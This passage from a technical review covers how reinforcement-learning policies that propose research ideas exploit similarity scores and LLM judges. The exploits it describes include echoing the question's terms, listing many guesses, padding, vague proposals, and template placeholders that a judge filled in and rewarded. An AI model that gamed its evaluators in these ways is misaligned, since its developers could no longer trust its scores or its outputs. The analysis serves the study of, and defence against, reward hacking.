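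The most direct way to limit echoing is to remove the expected terms from the question. Salimi and colleagues use the instructions described earlier to do this. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits what the question-writing model reads. It splits each paper into research goal, background, method and experimental design. One step writes the question from only the goal and background, and another writes a reference answer from the method and experimental design.

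Wang and colleagues score research plans with a checklist instead of a single similarity rating. Each paper has ten yes/no criteria, and a language model decides which of them a plan meets. If the question already implies a criterion, the policy can satisfy it by paraphrasing the question. In the running example, the policy could meet an invented criterion such as "the method must work in high dimensions" this way. Wang and colleagues found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. In their own dataset the figure is 3.7%, or about one criterion for every three papers.

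Some leakage remains because the separation is incomplete. A language model proposes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and the reference answer together. The pipeline then merges the two sets, removes duplicates and keeps the ten most important criteria. Ranking against the reference answer favors criteria about the method, but it does not exclude those from the question. A paper's background can also hint at its solution. For example, the introduction to a paper that proposes flows may well describe bell curves as too rigid.

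Models trained on this dataset won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while models trained the same way on an existing dataset, RubricHub Science, won 28.2%. Lower leakage may have contributed, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, Wang and colleagues added criteria for experimental design. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing the policy from paraphrasing the question. Even when the question doesn't leak the expected terms, the policy can still guess some of them from its knowledge of the field.

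*IdeaAnchor* (2026) gives less weight to matching the reference. Its criteria check whether a proposal addresses the gaps left by earlier papers, and its prompt describes the published solution as one of several valid answers. Repeating that solution's terms should then earn less, and a good alternative can earn full reward. However, the policy receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers, so a proposal might pass by restating their gaps in the right vocabulary without addressing them.

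### Rewarding similarity only up to a point

A reward that keeps rising until the two texts are identical makes copying the best strategy. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, ran into this when they trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would handle them badly. The rewrite was supposed to keep the meaning, so the reward included the cosine similarity $s$ between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. In early versions this part of the reward increased as $s$ approached 1. The policy responded with minimal edits, and training collapsed earlier. They replaced it with

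$$r_{\text{sem}} = \begin{cases} +0.5 & \text{if } s \ge 0.70,\\ -0.5 & \text{if } s < 0.70. \end{cases}$$

Above the threshold, moving closer to the original doesn't increase the reward. But the policy collapsed later in training. At step 2,000, the most frequent pair of words in its rewrites occurred 30 times. By step 3,500, "high high" occurred 1,965 times.

The similarity term may have had too little weight to prevent this. Failing the similarity check lowers the reward by 0.8 points in total, while the reward for difficulty can reach 2 points, so a rewrite that loses the meaning can still earn a higher total reward. The repetitive rewrites may also have passed the check. Zogaj and colleagues avoided the problem by monitoring repetition, grammar and naturalness and choosing an earlier checkpoint.

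Their policy had the original sentence in its prompt and could copy it directly. A policy that writes research ideas has to discover the terms first, so its tendency to copy them should be weaker, though still present.

Zhang and colleagues used a threshold differently, in training a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. With a threshold $\tau$, their similarity reward is

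$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.8, for example, a similarity of 0.8 gets no reward, 0.9 gets a reward of 0.5, and 1.0 gets the full reward. The threshold stops the policy from learning from small differences between poor answers, but above it the reward still increases all the way to the reference.

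GRPO also cancels much of the formula's effect. Above the threshold $\tau$, the formula only subtracts one constant from the similarity and divides by another, and neither step changes a standardized advantage. If all eight answers lie above $\tau$, their advantages are the same as they would be with the raw cosine. The threshold changes training only when at least one answer in the group falls below it.

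Zhang and colleagues needed a further check because their embedding model understood both Tibetan and Chinese, so an answer that mixed the two could score well. A simple rule that inspects the script of each character detects this mixing. No rule that simple can detect an answer that echoes the expected terms, because it is written in normal technical English.

For research ideas, the main problem with a threshold is that it cannot correct the scorer's ranking of the answers. In the word-count example, any threshold low enough to accept the honest match also accepts the opposite claim and the string of terms. Raising the threshold excludes the honest match first. A flat reward above the threshold removes the incentive to refine an answer that only repeats the expected terms, but once such an answer passes, it receives the same reward as a real idea.

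### Subtracting the similarity that comes for free

Since repeating the question already produces some similarity, one can try to reward only what an answer adds. Gu and colleagues do this in *MoRI* with a contrastive similarity term. Let $E$ be the embedding model, $\hat y$ the generated method, $y^*$ the paper's actual method, $x$ the research context and $m$ the paper's motivation. The term is

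$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \cos\big(E(\hat y), E(y^*)\big) - \cos\big(E(x \oplus m), E(y^*)\big),$$

where $x \oplus m$ is the context followed by the motivation, that is, the text in the policy's prompt. The second cosine is the score of a policy that simply copies its prompt. This matters in *MoRI* because the prompt gives a lot away. During reinforcement learning the policy receives the motivation extracted from the real paper, which includes the principles and the general direction behind the solution.

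The subtraction affects training mainly because Gu and colleagues then convert the difference into a stepped reward. A difference below 0.01 earns 0, one from 0.01 to 0.05 earns 0.5, one from 0.05 to 0.1 earns 0.8, and anything higher earns 1. If copying the prompt gives a cosine of 0.70, an answer at 0.72 earns 0.5 and one at 0.81 earns 1. Without these steps, the subtraction would barely affect training, because the second cosine is the same for every answer to a question and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean (as long as the answers are long enough to avoid a separate length penalty).

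This sets a separate threshold for each question, which is better than using one for all of them. When the prompt already resembles the solution, the policy has to come closer to the solution to earn any reward. But the gain still measures resemblance. In the word-count example, subtracting the question's cosine leaves the string of terms with a gain of 0.41 and the honest match with almost none.

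Gu and colleagues combine this term with another that covers only the 25% of tokens (words or parts of words) in the real method about which the model is most uncertain. The second term rewards reasoning that makes these tokens more probable, which gives little weight to stock phrases such as "we propose to" and more to technical choices. But reasoning that merely mentions the right rare terms could also make them more probable.

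When the policy was trained on this second reward alone, its reasoning grew longer and degenerated into gibberish. After 100 training steps, an LLM judge gave its ideas an average of 2.51 out of 5. Training on the contrastive term alone averaged 3.05, and a mixture with 70% of the weight on the contrastive term averaged 3.15. These results support using the two rewards together, but they don't show whether subtracting the baseline helped, because none of the paper's three ablations removes it.

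An LLM judge scored the final model 3.19 and a model trained only to imitate examples 2.99. Three human experts rated 15 of the final model's ideas but none of the imitation-trained model's, so there is no human evidence that the reinforcement learning itself improved the ideas.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, subtract a different quantity. They trained a model to explain the answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, and noticed that the embeddings of all explanations were close together. Their similarity reward is

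$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $v_{\text{gen}}$ is the embedding of the generated explanation, $v_{\text{gt}}$ that of the correct one, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. An explanation now earns reward only for being closer to its own reference than to the average text.

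Here the subtracted term depends on the answer, so it does not cancel within a group. It should penalize both a common writing style and text like the hotel review, which got its score from being close to everything. It does little against the echo, because the echo's terms are specific to this particular paper and bring the text closer to that paper than to the average.

In comparisons by three LLM judges, the model trained with this embedding reward had the highest rating, at 1554 Elo points (a scale from chess on which higher is better). The model trained with the word-overlap metric ROUGE reached 1507, and the one trained with an LLM judge as the scorer reached 1481. Adding ROUGE to the embedding reward lowered the rating by 12 points, which fits Pappone and colleagues' view that counting words encourages a model to memorize key terms. But their questions had known answers, and every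 version of the reward also gave credit for choosing the right one. A research question has no known answer to reward, and Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still game the similarity reward.

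## Why does listing many candidate ideas raise the score?

When a policy can't predict which method a paper used, it can name several. The list in the running example names ten, including the reference idea, normalizing flows. If the scorer only checks whether the reference idea appears in the answer, the correct verdict is yes, and the nine other methods don't affect it.

Such a scorer measures recall, which here means the share of the reference's content that the answer contains. Precision is the share of the answer's content that the reference contains. A wrong guess lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged, so a reward based on recall alone does not penalize wrong guesses.

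### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose that each idea the policy could write matches the reference with probability $p$, independently of the others. An answer with $k$ ideas then contains a match with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each idea has probability $p = 0.05$ of matching, a list of one idea scores 0.05 on average and a list of ten independent ideas scores 0.40, although the individual ideas are no better. If at most one of the ten can match, the average is 0.50. Ten variants of the same method succeed or fail together, so listing them all raises the score little.

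A list also gives the scorer more chances to accept a wrong idea. The single-call judge in Salimi and colleagues' benchmark accepted about 3.7% of non-matches. If a judge with this error rate assessed each idea separately and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one idea from a list of ten wrong ones about 31% of the time.

One fix is to reward F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. If there is one reference idea and one of the $k$ listed ideas matches it, precision is $1/k$ and recall is 1, so the reward is $2/(k+1)$. A stricter fix is to divide the reward by $k$. The table gives the expected reward under each rule at $p = 0.05$.

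| Ideas in the answer | Recall | F1 | Recall divided by $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.642 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.785 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

F1 still rewards listing several ideas. The score is highest with six ideas, and even 30 ideas score slightly higher than one. Two ideas score higher than one whenever $p$ is below one half, which will be true of nearly every research question. F1 discourages listing only when the policy is already fairly sure of the answer.

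Dividing by $k$ removes the incentive. If the ideas have match probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\Pr(\text{at least one match}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i,$$

whether or not the ideas are independent. The policy can do no better than to name its single most likely idea.

### How GRPO can undo the repair

This argument concerns the expected reward, but GRPO trains on standardized advantages, which don't depend on the scale of the rewards within a group. Suppose one answer in a group of eight lists ten ideas and the other seven name one idea each. If only the list contains a match, its reward is 0.1 and all the others are 0. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as if its reward were 1.

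With the same 5% chance per idea, this happens in 28% of such groups. Averaged over all outcomes, the list's advantage is about +0.65 and each single idea's is about −0.09, so training favors the list despite the division by $k$. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not standardize, the list's average advantage is −0.009. Per-idea scoring therefore works as intended with Dr. GRPO but can fail with the standard algorithm when matches are rare.

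A developer could avoid the problem by scoring only one randomly chosen idea from each answer. A list of ten equally likely ideas would then receive a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, the same as a single idea, so standardization would have no difference between them to magnify. Scoring only the first idea would also work, although the policy could then add more ideas without lowering its reward.

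### Which idea scorers pay for lists?

Many idea scorers work much like recall tests. *Debate as Reward* has Analysts count which core elements are reflected and which are missing, and surplus methods don't change that count. Checklists such as those in *PaperGym* have the same weakness when each criterion checks only whether something is present. A careful judge may still reject an obvious list, but it has to rely on its own sense of what an idea is, because the count includes no rule against lists.

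With word counts, the benefit of a list depends on how the score is computed. The short answer "Estimate mutual information with normalizing flows" contains five of the eight reference words from the earlier example. The ten-method list contains six, because "variational autoencoders" adds one, so a keyword scorer would rate the list higher. But the cosine similarity falls from 0.67 for the short answer to about 0.46 for the list, because every wrong method lengthens the answer's vector. One method chosen at random from the ten would also average about 0.46, so under cosine scoring the list gains almost nothing over a random guess.

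A trained embedding model may reward lists for another reason. As a simplification, assume that the vector of a list points in the average direction of its ideas' vectors, and that any two different ideas have cosine $c$. A list of $k$ ideas then has cosine

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

with the reference if it contains the match, and $c/m$ if it does not. With $c = 0.7$ and ten ideas, these values are 0.85 and 0.82. A single right idea would score 1.00 and a single wrong one 0.70. Since most single ideas are wrong, the list usually scores higher, and it does so even when it contains no match, because an average lies fairly close to everything. A yes/no threshold of 0.9 would reverse this, as only the single right idea would pass. Subtracting the similarity to an average text, as Pappone and colleagues do, should also make the list less attractive.

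### Emotion words and critiques

The clearest observed case comes from emotion recognition. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to name a person's emotions in its own words from a short video. The reward compared these words with human annotators' labels. During training, the model began to produce long answers full of emotion words.

The reward is already a form of F1, whose precision term is meant to discourage long lists, but the scorer merges similar words before calculating precision. It groups different forms of a word, then synonyms, then neighboring emotions on an emotion wheel (a chart that groups specific emotions under broader ones), and removes duplicates within each group. Ten words may therefore count as three guesses, while each new word is another chance to match a label. An idea scorer that merges similar proposals before counting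 them would have the same loophole.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the model names more emotions than the annotators did. With $k$ predicted words, $n$ labels and $k > n$, they are

$$P_1=\frac{1}{k-n+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{n}{k},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log n}{\log k}.$$

For three emotion labels and six predicted words, the multipliers $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61, so $P_3$ is the mildest penalty. With only one label, as with one reference idea, $P_1$ and $P_2$ both become $1/k$, while $P_3$ becomes zero for any list, even one that contains the match. $P_3$ would therefore be the harshest penalty for research ideas. It would also be the only one whose effect standardization could not undo, because standardization cannot rescale a reward of zero.

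All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty, 67.44 with $P_1$, 67.79 with $P_2$ and 68.05 with $P_3$. A later paper, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the same behavior and reports the same scores except for $P_1$, which it gives as 67.60. The model without reinforcement learning scored 62.52, so most of the gain remained under each penalty and did not depend on long lists. But the test score is the same metric that ignores synonyms, so a small drop could mean either worse recognition or less exploitation of the metric.

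GRPO can cancel a division by $k$, but $P_1$ and $P_2$ still worked here, probably because emotion labels are much easier to match than a paper's method. A long list is then usually compared with short answers that also earn a reward, and the penalty determines which ranks higher.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered the exploit in a task closer to comparing ideas. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they trained models to compare two chatbot responses, critique them and choose the better one. A second language model extracted the points in the generated critiques and measured how well they agreed with a human's critiques.

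Before training, they tested several versions of this comparison on 49 hand-labeled examples. With all critique points included and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, recall identified good critiques with 94% accuracy, F1 with 86% and precision with 80%. Recall looked like the best reward, but when they trained with it, the model wrote too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse while the reward increased. The test could not reveal this weakness because the critiques in the 49 examples came from models that were not rewarded for padding them.

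Switching to F1 helped for a while. With longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, the similarity reward rose unreasonably, and the model chose the better response less often. Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised the score, but the scorer may have counted each copy of a correct critique as another match. If an answer makes one correct point and three wrong ones against a single human critique, its F1 is 0.40. With ten copies of the correct point, all counted, its F1 rises to 0.87. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's prompt so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

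Their reward also used a threshold, giving full reward for any F1 above 0.5. With one reference idea, a list of two guesses that includes a match has an F1 of 0.67 and passes, while a list of three has exactly 0.50 and fails. This rule blocks long lists but doesn't penalize a second guess, which at $p = 0.05$ nearly doubles the expected reward, from 0.050 to 0.098.

A falling rate of correct choices warned that the critique reward had come apart from quality. Training on research ideas offers no comparable check.

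### Hedging in captions and short answers

Vague alternatives are a close relative of lists. A model that describes images can write "a red or orange car" and be right either way. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes two measures against this. A judge compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image, and counts hedging as an error when the image supports a definite claim. A separate rule then counts phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" and multiplies the reward by

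$$\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ the strength of the penalty. With $c = 0.2$, for instance, five phrases above the allowance would cut the reward to 37%.

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* can check details against the image, so it does not penalize a correct detail for being absent from the reference caption. An idea scorer has only the reference text, so it cannot distinguish a sound addition from a bad guess.

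Listing is not inevitable, however. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO to answer factual questions that require combining several paragraphs. Its average answer grew from 2.6 words to between 3.6 and 5.5, depending on the judge's configuration. With the most thorough judge, 17.5% of answers contained the correct answer plus further words, up from 2.0% before training. This could have been a sign that the model was offering several guesses per question.

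Few answers listed several candidates with the correct one among them. A separate language model graded the answers and put at most 0.7% of them in this category under any version of the reward. Among answers that contained the correct one plus extra words, the share was 1.2% with the most thorough judge, and 95.6% were simply correct. The extra words were mostly harmless details, such as the year of a film.

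The form of the reward probably explains much of this. The judge in *SanSi* receives the policy's different answers to a question, without the correct answer, and divides a total probability of 1 among them. Each answer's share is its reward, so an answer that names two cities competes with answers that name one. The judge does not check whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the text, so the result does not contradict the arithmetic for recall. It suggests that comparing answers with each other may discourage lists better than checking each one separately, at least for questions with one short answer.

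None of these papers measured how often policies list many candidates when proposing research ideas. The arithmetic shows a clear incentive to do so, and in two of the four tasks, policies trained with rewards that counted matches did list many candidates. It is unknown how often a policy would do the same when a judge compares research ideas.

### A list that looks like one idea

Every per-idea rule requires someone to count the ideas. Emotion words are easy to count. Ideas are not, and the policy can present several of them as one. Here is another invented answer to the example question:

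- *The framework (invented):* "A unified framework that estimates mutual information by combining normalizing flows, diffusion models, kernel density estimates and adversarial critics, with a learned module that weights their outputs for each dataset."

This counts as one idea, so dividing by $k$ has no effect. A rule that checks for "or" would also miss it, because the methods are joined by "and". A judge that checks for the paper's core method will find flows and may treat the rest as supporting details.

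The framework is also harder to fault than the plain list, because many good papers combine methods, and an average of several estimators can work better than any one of them. The honest match also has two components, a flow and a bound on mutual information, but they do different jobs. The flow represents the distribution, and the bound provides the objective for fitting it. The four methods in the framework, by contrast, are substitutes for one another. A judge could therefore be told to identify each component's job and treat components with the same job as separate guesses. No published test shows how reliably a judge can do this.

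Another approach is to measure precision, the share of the idea's mechanisms that occur in the reference. The framework would score one in four if the weighting module were not counted. But the same rule would penalize a sound idea that goes beyond the paper, such as flows combined with a new way to detect when the estimate is unreliable. It would push the policy even closer to reproducing only the published method.

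### The cost of allowing only one idea

The simplest rule is to require one idea per answer and give no reward to anything else. This works for scoring but makes the policy less useful for research, because it discourages varied answers. Suppose three methods are reasonable given the question alone, and the paper used flows with probability 0.40, a diffusion model with probability 0.35 or a nearest-neighbor method with probability 0.25. A policy that always answers "flows" earns 0.40 on average. A policy that names each method with the same probability that the paper used it earns $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. Training favors the first policy, and a researcher who asks that policy for several answers will get flows each time.

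Limiting answers to a single idea also excludes useful conditions. "Use a nearest-neighbor method in low dimensions and a flow in high dimensions" is better advice than either half alone, but it contains two ideas, so dividing by the number of ideas, $k$, would halve its reward. Allowing a second idea without penalty would permit such answers, but the policy would soon include one on every question, whether or not it added anything, because two unpenalized guesses earn nearly twice as much reward as one.

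Requiring the same number of ideas in every answer, for example three, avoids this. The policy can then no longer add ideas, so the best way to raise the chance of a match is to make the three different from each other. In the example, it would cover all three directions instead of repeating flows. However, the training signal becomes less precise. GRPO normally gives the whole answer one advantage, so a match reinforces two wrong ideas along with the right one. To prevent that, the developer would have to score and credit each idea separately. The rule also doesn't prevent frameworks, since each of the three ideas could be one.

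## How do padded, vague and empty answers earn reward?

A policy that proposes only one idea per answer can still earn undeserved reward. Salimi and colleagues saw policies write excessively long ideas and ideas too vague to act on, and one policy stopped writing ideas at all.

Answers may grow longer during training because the scorer gives long answers higher scores. The training algorithm can also lengthen answers, even when length does not affect the score. These causes need different remedies, and a plot of average length does not distinguish between them.

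### How GRPO favors long rejected answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the algorithm's contribution to a single division. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. To raise the average reward, the standard update multiplies the gradient of this sum by the answer's advantage:

$$(r_i - \bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

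where $q$ is the question, $o_i$ the answer, $|o_i|$ its number of tokens and $o_{i,t}$ its token at position $t$. Every token has the weight $r_i - \bar r$, however long the answer is. GRPO divides this weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the answer's length:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Suppose the scorer accepts one answer out of eight, which gives each rejected answer an advantage of −0.38. Dividing this by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.0076 in a 50-token answer, but only −0.0019 in a 200-token answer. Training therefore discourages the long answer much less, and long answers gradually make up more of the rejected ones. Among accepted answers, the same division favors short ones. But as long as the scorer rejects nearly all answers, the average length will probably rise.

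An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones.

The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula contains no division by length. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations and found the division in the code of all five. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, averaged 8,206 characters, compared with 4,965 for its correct answers. Liu and colleagues caution against treating this gap as proof of the bias, because hard problems may both require longer answers and produce more mistakes.

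### Dr. GRPO and the formula in *Debate as Reward*

Dr. GRPO, the correction Liu and colleagues propose, removes both divisions. In code, a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces the actual length. The method still subtracts the group's mean reward. Because that mean includes the answer's own reward, advantages in a group of eight average seven eighths of their proper size, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

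Liu and colleagues tested the correction on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both GRPO and the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Once the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer only with GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the correction when answers get longer but no more accurate.

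Salimi and colleagues chose Dr. GRPO to avoid rewarding verbose ideas, but the formula they print is a different one:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i \cdot \frac{|o_i|^{-1}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} |o_j|^{-1}},$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the standardized advantage and $G$ the group size. The numerator restores the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes. The denominator is the same for every answer in the group, so it cannot change how a long answer fares against a short one. In the next table, four of eight answers have 50 tokens, four have 200, and the scorer accepts one. Only the ratios matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale.

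| Rule | Weight per token, short rejected answer | Weight per token, long rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0076 | −0.0019 | 4 to 1 |
| Formula in *Debate as Reward* | −0.60 | −0.15 | 4 to 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.125 | −0.125 | 1 to 1 |

The printed formula therefore has the same length bias as GRPO within each group. Salimi and colleagues also describe this bias backwards. They write that longer outputs accumulate disproportionately large gradients under GRPO, but Liu and colleagues found that dividing by output length weakens the gradients of longer outputs.

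The paper lists "dr. grpo" as the loss type in its settings, so the training run itself may have been correct. If the code instead follows the printed formula, the algorithm could have contributed to the overlong ideas.

### When the scorer prefers length

Dr. GRPO makes the update follow the score accurately, so it doesn't prevent padding when padded answers score higher on average. If a scorer accepts 5% of padded answers and 3% of concise ones, padded answers have the higher average advantage and become more frequent. A model might even learn to pad faster with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, which weakens the reinforcement of long accepted answers.

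Trained embedding models can rate longer texts as more similar, even though filler lowers cosine similarity when it is computed from plain word counts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, then to longer extracts of up to 150 words. As the extracts grew, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a general text encoder, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which is made for comparing sentences. Longer texts lie closer to a direction that all the texts share, but subtracting the average vector did not remove the dependence on length. Reference ideas probably lie near such a direction too, in which case padding would bring an answer closer to almost any of them. However, the experiment compared comments of equal length with each other, so it does not measure how much padding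 raises an answer's similarity to a fixed reference.

Length may also be a proxy for how much the meaning shifts within a text. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that embeddings crowd together mainly when such shifts occur. If so, filler that wanders between subjects would raise similarity more than filler that repeats one point.

Trained reward models differ in whether they favor verbose or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether such models prefer correct solutions of mathematics problems to incorrect ones. A reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The four other models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, built on Llama, chose it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An intervention meant to cancel the bias raised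 the Llama model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but it lowered the DeBERTa model's from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

LLM judges differ in the same way. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them, three judges preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned toward the shorter text. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Developers therefore have to test the judge they use on pairs of answers that differ only in the amount of filler.

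Policies learn to exploit this weakness in training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote implausibly long replies that kept reaffirming earlier details. These replies did less well when Claude 4.5 Opus judged them. Claude 4.5 Opus is much stronger than the training judge and also took no part in the training, so either difference could explain the result.

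Padding can also earn reward by asserting that the answer is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. The policy learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. An idea judge has a reference for every question, so unsupported claims of correctness may affect its scores less.

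Extra text can change which problem the judge grades. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes mathematics policies that appended an unrelated problem and its solution to their answers. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. This happened only when the rules allowed text after the answer.

For research ideas, Salimi and colleagues mention overlong answers but publish no length measurements. They print the starting model's and the trained policy's answers to three questions. By a rough count, the trained policy's ideas have 200, 110 and 110 words, and the starting model's have 85, 55 and 150. Three examples are too few to show a trend, and each of the trained policy's ideas was selected for novelty from ten candidates.

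### Why a vague idea is hard to reject

The padded answer in the running example proposes "a more expressive family of distributions". Normalizing flows fit this description, but so do diffusion models and mixtures of bell curves, so the proposal would be compatible with a paper on any of them.

A vague idea works like a list whose items nobody has written down. A rule that divides the reward by the number of ideas counts it as one, so the policy pays nothing for covering many methods. Whether this is profitable depends on how the judge treats incomplete matches. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's best specific guess is right, $V$ the chance that a vague idea is compatible with the reference, and $c$ the chance that the judge accepts a compatible but vague idea. If the judge accepts every correct specific idea and no incompatible one, vagueness earns more when

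$$cV > p.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $V = 0.5$, a vague idea earns more reward on average than a specific one if the judge accepts more than one in ten compatible vague ideas. Vagueness therefore has the greatest advantage on hard questions, where a specific guess is unlikely to be right.

Partial credit makes vague answers even safer. On the 1-to-10 rubric of He-Yueya and colleagues, an idea that lacks a core mechanism can score 5. Suppose a specific guess scores 9 when it is right, which happens one time in twenty, and 3 otherwise. Its average score is 3.3, so a policy that stays vague and scores 5 every time earns more reward.

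The Evaluator's instructions in *Debate as Reward* allow the same leniency. The Evaluator must reject an idea that "diverges from or contradicts" the paper's fundamental method, and a sufficiently abstract idea does neither clearly. The judge's low recall shows that it was much stricter in practice than this wording suggests, perhaps because of the Analysts' list of missing elements.

A better test for a judge to apply is whether a researcher who had only the generated idea would know which method to build. Of the four answers in the running example, only the honest match passes. This test can penalize good ideas that deliberately leave a component open. A judge could allow for that by requiring detail only in the parts presented as contributions.

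### The idea that the judge wrote

The policy in Salimi and colleagues' failed run gave the emptiest answers. It wrote "... your detailed explanation here ..." in the space for its reasoning and "... your answer here ..." in the space for its idea. The judge gave these answers a reward of 1.

Salimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's input, which contained the research question, the paper's abstract and the policy's answer. While reasoning, the judge filled in the placeholder with an idea that answered the question, probably taken from the abstract. It then compared this idea with the abstract and correctly found a close match, although the policy had not supplied the idea.

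The placeholder could plausibly have come from the policy's prompt, although the paper doesn't identify its source. The prompt shows the required format with bracketed text such as "[State the specific gap inferred from the question]". At the start of training, a model will occasionally copy a template instead of filling it in, and GRPO can begin reinforcing this behavior once a single copy earns a reward.

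Like the echo, the placeholder works for every question, so it could spread quickly once the judge had rewarded it. By epoch 11, when the average reward was close to 1.0, the policy had little chance of recovering, because an honest idea can't earn a positive advantage in a group where every placeholder is accepted. Suppose a group contains seven accepted placeholders and one honest idea. If the judge wrongly rejects the idea, its standardized advantage is −2.65. If the judge accepts it, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

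After finding the exploit, the researchers changed the judge. The Analyst's published prompt now forbids creating an idea when the text is only a placeholder and instructs the Analyst to end the discussion. The Evaluator's prompt has no such instruction, so it depends on the Analysts to detect placeholders.

Reference-based judges have failed like this on other tasks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained on problems with known solutions began to write only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting its answers even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The weakness appeared across datasets, prompt formats and model families. The paper recommends leaving the question out of the judge's prompt where possible, which makes it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself. That would help less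 with research ideas, because the reference already contains the solution.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that a policy can delegate its task to a generative judge. An embedding model can't be exploited this way, since it only converts text into a vector. Less obvious placeholders carry the same risk. For example, the invented answer "Replace the bell-curve family with the flexible alternative best suited to tightening the bound" reads like a proposal but doesn't name the alternative. A judge that has just read about flows may mistakenly treat the answer as if it named them.

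Splitting the judge's work into two calls should protect better than a warning in the prompt. The first call would include only the generated idea, and the judge would write down the method it specifies, or "none". The second call would compare that description with the reference. Because the first call leaves out the reference, the judge could not copy the solution from it, though it might still supply the solution from general knowledge. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement for research ideas, and it would add one call for each of the tens of thousands of ideas in a training run.

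### Penalizing length

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *MoRI*) gives the most detailed example of a length penalty for research ideas, though it rewards ideas for matching a researcher's taste and uses no reference idea. Gu, Lin and colleagues had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 ideas. For each rater, they trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy against it. As with an idea-similarity reward, a learned scorer reads the proposals, and the policy can exploit style to raise its score.

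The reward is the predicted taste score minus penalties for poor quality, invalid format and excessive length. With $L$ the length in characters, the length penalty is

$$p_{\text{len}} = 2\,\min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{L-2000}{2000}\right)\right).$$

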